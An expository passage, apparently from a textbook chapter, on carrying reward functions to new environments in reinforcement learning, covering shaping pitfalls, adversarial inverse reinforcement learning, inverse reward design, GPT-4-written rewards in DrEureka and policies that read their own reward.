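A frozen policy must rely on what it has already learned when it is used with a new partner, maze or road. If more training is possible, an engineer can instead keep the reward, discard the policy and train a new one in the target environment. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the classic argument for this approach and credit it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A reward describes what the agent should achieve, while a policy describes how to achieve it in one environment. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make the policy unusable while the reward remains valid.

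Suppose someone swaps the docking robot's motor wires, so that the command for east now moves it west. The frozen policy drives away from the dock. The reward of 1 for docking still fits the job, and a robot that retrains with it can learn the new controls. But the robot has to find the dock by chance again, so a sparse reward brings back the exploration problem in every new environment. A dense reward would shorten the search if its extra terms were still correct there.

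### A shaping term tied to the old controls

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment if the program calculates the shaping term from the states the agent actually visits. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee can fail when the dynamics change if the term is instead a function of the state and the action.

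The corridor of cells 0 to 4 is enough to show the failure. Docking in cell 4 pays 1, γ = 0.9, and the potential Φ is minus the distance to the dock. Pressing "right" in cell 2 takes the robot to cell 3, so the shaping term is 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Suppose the designer works out this term for every cell and button and stores the results:

| Cell | Pressing "right" | Pressing "left" |
|---|---|---|
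| 0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

In the original corridor, this table gives exactly the right shaping, and a robot that trains with it learns to dock. Now the controls are reversed, and the designer retrains the robot with the same table. A robot that starts in cell 2 and always presses "right" moves to cell 1, then to cell 0, and then bumps into the wall forever. Its return is

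1.1 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.9² × 1.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 12.71

A robot that presses "left" twice reaches the dock and earns

−0.7 + 0.9 × (−0.8 + 1) = −0.52

The best policy under the stored table is therefore to push against the wrong end of the corridor. This policy presses the same button as the old one, so retraining reproduces the failure the designer wanted to fix.

Recalculating the term from the cells the robot actually reaches fixes the fault. The route to the dock then earns 1.1 + 0.9 × (1.0 + 1) = 2.9, and pushing against the wall earns −0.7 + 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.9² × 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0. The difference of 0.9 is the value of docking from cell 2 without shaping.

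Few designers would write out such a table, but any reward that uses an action as a stand-in for its result has the same weakness. For example, a reward for pressing the accelerator encourages driving forward on a dry road but spinning the wheels on ice. This weakness is harder to notice when a neural network has learned the reward from examples of states and actions.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

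Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains an expert's demonstrations. An engineer can then train with that reward in a new environment, where copying the expert's actions might fail. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero for everything does, because it makes every policy optimal.

Most current methods rule out a reward of zero by assuming that the expert chooses better actions more often but still acts somewhat randomly. Under this assumption, such a reward would predict completely random actions. The assumption does not rule out shaping, however. An expert who wants to dock would give the same demonstrations with or without potential-based shaping, so the inferred reward may contain shaping terms that work only in the environment where the expert acted.

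Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to separate the two. It trains a policy to act like the expert, together with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert and not from the policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). For example, if exp(f) is 0.6 and the policy takes the action 20% of the time, D is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. This positive reward encourages the policy to take the action more often. If the policy took the action 60% of the time, D would be 50% and the reward would be zero.

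If f can be any function of state and action, then by the end of training it equals the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. As a reward, this is the expert's old policy in another form, and an agent that retrains with it learns to repeat the old actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, and the other two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g as the reward for the new environment and discards h.

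Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the training environment is deterministic, and all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the corridor, all five cells are linked, but only because the robot can stay in cell 0 by bumping into the wall. If it couldn't, every move would be between an even cell and an odd one. A bonus for even cells and an equal penalty for odd ones would then add the same total to every endless path from a given cell, so no demonstration could rule them out. In a new building where the robot could stand still, it might stop in an even cell and collect the bonus forever.

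The leftover constant can also matter if the agent's actions determine when an episode ends. With an extra 1 per step, the corridor robot could earn 10 by never docking, but only 2.8 by going straight to the dock from cell 2.

### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on two changes of environment. In the maze, a point had to reach a goal by going around a wall on the left, and in the target environment it had to go around on the right. In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot known as the ant had to run forward, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They inferred each reward in the source environment and trained a new policy with it in the target. These are the average scores over five runs, measured with the true reward:

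| What moved to the target | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward based on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward based on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy that imitated the expert, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The state-and-action reward led the agent back to the old route, which the wall now blocked, and the agent scored about the same as the frozen policy. This is the same failure as in the corridor, but with a learned reward. The disabled ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs with the state-only reward, but did not move forward at all with the state-and-action reward.

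The ranking reversed when the environment stayed the same. On an ordinary ant, AIRL's policy scored 1,239 with the state-and-action reward and 1,089 with the state-only reward, so testing only in the source environment would have favoured the reward that failed to transfer.

With the state-only reward, the disabled ant still scored far below the 315.5 it reached with the true reward. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests and found a similar gap, with the ant scoring 176, compared with 433 for the true reward. They attribute the gap to the true reward's penalty for large motor forces, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent. The retrained ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

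Qureshi and colleagues' own method learned a reward based on both state and action and scored 348. It used a different potential, which measures how much the agent can influence its next state. A reward that includes actions can therefore transfer well, at least to this ant. The theorem does not cover this case, because the true reward there also depends on actions. An engineer who knows that large forces are harmful could also write a penalty for them by hand and learn only the rest of the reward.

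### When a recovered reward is reliable elsewhere

Later work has mostly made the limits clearer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that standard methods cannot guarantee transfer to new dynamics or a new discount factor, but that transfer to new starting states is trivial to guarantee. In the paper's example, one reward gives 1 if an action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if it moves the agent, while another gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. If each result happens half the time, both rewards average 0.75 and lead to identical behaviour. If the dynamics change so that the action never moves the agent, the first reward gives twice as much as the second.

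*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises this example. If the training data cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only in how they distribute reward across possible next states, then for any true reward function, another fits the data equally well but has arbitrary values wherever the dynamics have changed. This worst-case result shows that the data alone cannot guarantee a correct reward function, but it does not show that a learned one will usually be wrong.

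Demonstrations in more than one environment can supply the missing information. In the corridor, an expert with normal controls presses "right" and an expert with reversed controls presses "left". The faulty table explains the normal demonstrations but not the reversed ones, so a learner with both could reject it. Earlier theory gave an exact test of whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant, but it assumed that the learner knows the experts' policies perfectly.

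Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing this test does not guarantee that a reward will transfer when the number of demonstrations is limited. Their counterexample has two states, and an expert earns 1 for each step it spends in one of them. In both training environments, the expert's actions have almost no effect on where it goes next, so its behaviour is nearly random and fits almost any reward. The environments pass the test because one action makes a tiny difference in one of them. A learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward and still explain the expert's behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions do determine the next state, a policy trained with the inferred reward earns about 4.8 less than the best possible policy,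 on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its demonstrations can't reveal, and the measure is the angles between these sets. If the angles are large enough, a reward inferred from demonstrations in two environments is guaranteed to work approximately under any dynamics. A reward inferred from one environment, such as a single robotics workshop, has this guarantee only for small changes to that environment.

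This makes the choice of training environments important, because demonstrations are expensive. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environment in which to ask the expert for the next demonstration. The learner first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. A lab could apply this by changing the weight or friction of an object before each demonstration.

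The method needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. The theory also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it does not help if the designer left out an important feature.

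Changing the goal adds another problem, because an inferred reward usually includes the old goal. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes reward transfer as unreliable for new combinations of dynamics and goals. Its method learns separate representations of dynamics and goals, so it can combine familiar dynamics with a goal that appeared in training only with other dynamics. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks, but it used limited supervision from the target environment.

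### Treating a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward has no hidden shaping to remove, but it may be wrong in situations its writer never considered. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study, for example, were correct for only one of the two layouts of food and water. Even a reward that works well may need changes before retraining. Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus when they took CaRL's recipe to a second driving simulator.

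*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, not as a definition that applies everywhere. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer expects only dirt and grass, so the reward does not mention lava. If a new environment contains lava, a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava.

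Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability of writing the weights v when the true weights are w is proportional to

exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)])

where ξ is the path that an agent with reward v would take in the training environment, φ(ξ) lists its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and E is the average over possible paths. The number β represents how reliable the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written weights to a range of possible true ones.

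No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The true weight on lava therefore doesn't affect the formula's result, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It is much more certain about grass, because a designer with different preferences about grass would probably have written a different reward.

The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. In an invented example, a direct route crosses one lava cell, and a detour loses 2 units of reward through extra steps. The robot considers lava weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the sampled rewards. The direct route then loses 20, so the robot takes the detour.

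"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of each test map. In the simplest version, the robot could identify lava, but the written reward gave lava an arbitrary weight. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

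Another version resembles the coin problem. Two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test one sensor read some lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The written reward relied on one sensor, so the literal robot could go to those lava cells. The robot with inverse reward design also gave weight to a reward based on the other sensor, which would have worked equally well in training, and it went to a target that both sensors identified. A CoinRun agent that assigned equal probability to "get the coin" and "reach the end" could hedge similarly, but it would have to plan with explicit rewards, which its frozen policy did not do.

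In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell and had no label for lava. It still usually avoided lava when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a program to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because that program sometimes classified lava as a target.

Planning for the worst case can also make the robot miss rewards. In the example with invented numbers, the robot avoided an unfamiliar cell that was as likely to be worth 20 as −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest asking the designer in such cases. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times during inference, and it assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. *Active Inverse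 Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption.

### Rewards written by a language model

If a reward needs revising for each new setting, a language model could do some of the work. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used GPT-4 to write both the reward and the ranges for domain randomisation, then trained policies in simulation and ran them on real robots without further training. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, their method does not carry a reward to the target environment. It writes a reward in the source that is meant to produce a policy that will transfer. The procedure has three stages:

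1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as programs. The researchers train a policy with each one, report the results to GPT-4 and ask for improved versions. The instructions ask for safe behaviour, such as smooth and stable movement.
2. A program runs the best policy in simulation while changing one physical property at a time, such as friction or gravity. It records the range over which the policy still works.
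3. GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and selects a range for each within those limits. It does this 16 times, and the researchers train new policies with each set of ranges.

The researchers' earlier method, Eureka, had no safety instruction and used no randomisation. It selected rewards by their success in the simulator, where a robot can score well by straining its motors or moving in ways that would fail on real hardware.

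The main test was for a four-legged robot to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. The table lists average results on the real robot:

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
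| DrEureka | DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The two rows without randomisation are especially useful for judging the effect of the reward, because their policies trained in the same simulator with different rewards. One walked most of the track and the other did not walk at all. This is strong evidence that a reward can affect zero-shot transfer to a real robot, although the comparison covers only one reward from each method, and GPT-4 might write a better or worse one on another attempt. The result has little to do with how dense the rewards are. Safety terms typically change what the agent learns to do, as the penalty beside the stairwell did for the docking robot.

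The human-designed and DrEureka rewards led to almost the same speed (1.32 and 1.35 m/s) with human-designed randomisation, so most of DrEureka's advantage over the human design came from its randomisation. GPT-4 needed the ranges from the second stage to choose that randomisation well. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers counted their speed as zero.

The average of the 16 policies is also a fairer measure than the best one. The researchers could identify the best policy only by running them all on the real robot, because each had trained under different conditions and their simulated scores were not comparable. The choice between average and best matters more in a second task, where a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, nearly three times the human-designed policy's 3.24. On average, the DrEureka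 policies turned it 4.67 radians and dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

Ma and colleagues then tried balancing the four-legged robot on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. It stayed on for 10.7 seconds on average in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. These times give an apparent retention of 144%, but they are not directly comparable because the simulator applied strong disturbances and a strap supported the real robot. In outdoor trials with its speed limited, the robot stayed on the ball for over four minutes.

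GPT-4 writes the reward, so it can change which policy is best, whereas Müller and Kudenko's vision-language model influenced only a potential. GPT-4 can therefore add useful safety terms, but it can also reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers guard against this by scoring each policy with a separate task measure.

### A policy that reads its own reward

In all these methods, the trained policy does not need the reward. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies whose only inputs are their recent rewards and actions. Such a policy can keep working when the camera or graphics change completely, because it never receives an image. However, the target environment must provide the reward at every step, because the policy has no useful information without it.

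This works only with a dense reward. Suppose the docking robot is on an open floor and its reward is minus its distance to the dock. A reward of −3 means it is somewhere on a circle of radius 3 around the dock. If it moves one step and the reward rises to −2, it was heading straight for the dock and should continue. If the reward falls, it should turn. If the robot were rewarded only for docking, it would receive zero for every move before that and learn nothing about where it was.

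Even a dense reward gives just one number at a time, so the policy has to combine several readings. Byrd and colleagues used a network with a memory and trained it with PPO, adding a term that pulled its actions toward those of an expert that could observe the full state. They also proved a bound on the cost of having less information. If the policy can work out its state to within an error of ε, and the optimal value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, then it loses at most

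Lε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy that observes the state. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1. Byrd and colleagues expect ε to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if the length of the history stays fixed. In a test where a point had to reach a target, the reward-reading policy achieved 98.7% of the maximum reward in one dimension, 95.9% in three and 57.2% in six. A policy that observed the state stayed above 99% throughout.

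They trained reward-reading policies on three tasks, where they reached 95% of the performance of state-based policies at moving a point to a target, 66% at balancing a pole on a cart and 70% at driving a car around a track. The racing game's usual reward was too sparse, so the researchers replaced it with

r = e^(−d) × cos θ

where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. The car sometimes left the centre of the track, apparently to find out from the change in reward which way to steer.

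The same driving policy then worked without further training in a 3D version of the game. It also steered a simulated mobile robot through digital scans of two real buildings. Changing the colours in the three original tasks made little difference to the scores, as expected, because the policy received no colour information. The test mainly confirms that the rewards and dynamics had stayed the same.

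In the scanned buildings, the reward depended on the robot's position and heading relative to a recorded path, so a real robot would have to locate itself to calculate the reward. An engineer with that information could also give the distance and angle directly to an ordinary policy, which would not have to infer them from a single number. Giving a policy the reward as an input is most useful when the reward is easier to measure than the state.

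Byrd and colleagues tested such a case with the pole and cart. They collected 100,000 samples from a version with images and trained one network to estimate the full state from them and another to estimate only the reward. The state-based policy's score fell from 915 with the true state to 189 with the estimated one, about the same as random actions. The policy that took the reward as input fell only from 836 to 736, keeping 88% of its score. The method needed labelled data from the target environment, but not reward measurements while the policy was running.

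The reward-reading policy can also act as a teacher. In the 3D racing game, a student that observed images drove the car while the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in each situation. The student learned to copy those actions and no longer needed the reward once trained. It reached nearly optimal performance in 70,000 steps, much faster than an agent that learned from scratch.

All of these tests kept the dynamics the same. Reading the reward might not help the corridor robot with reversed controls. In the original corridor, pressing "right" is always correct, so a policy could learn to do that and ignore the reward. Training would have to include both kinds of controls for a policy to benefit from checking whether the reward was rising.
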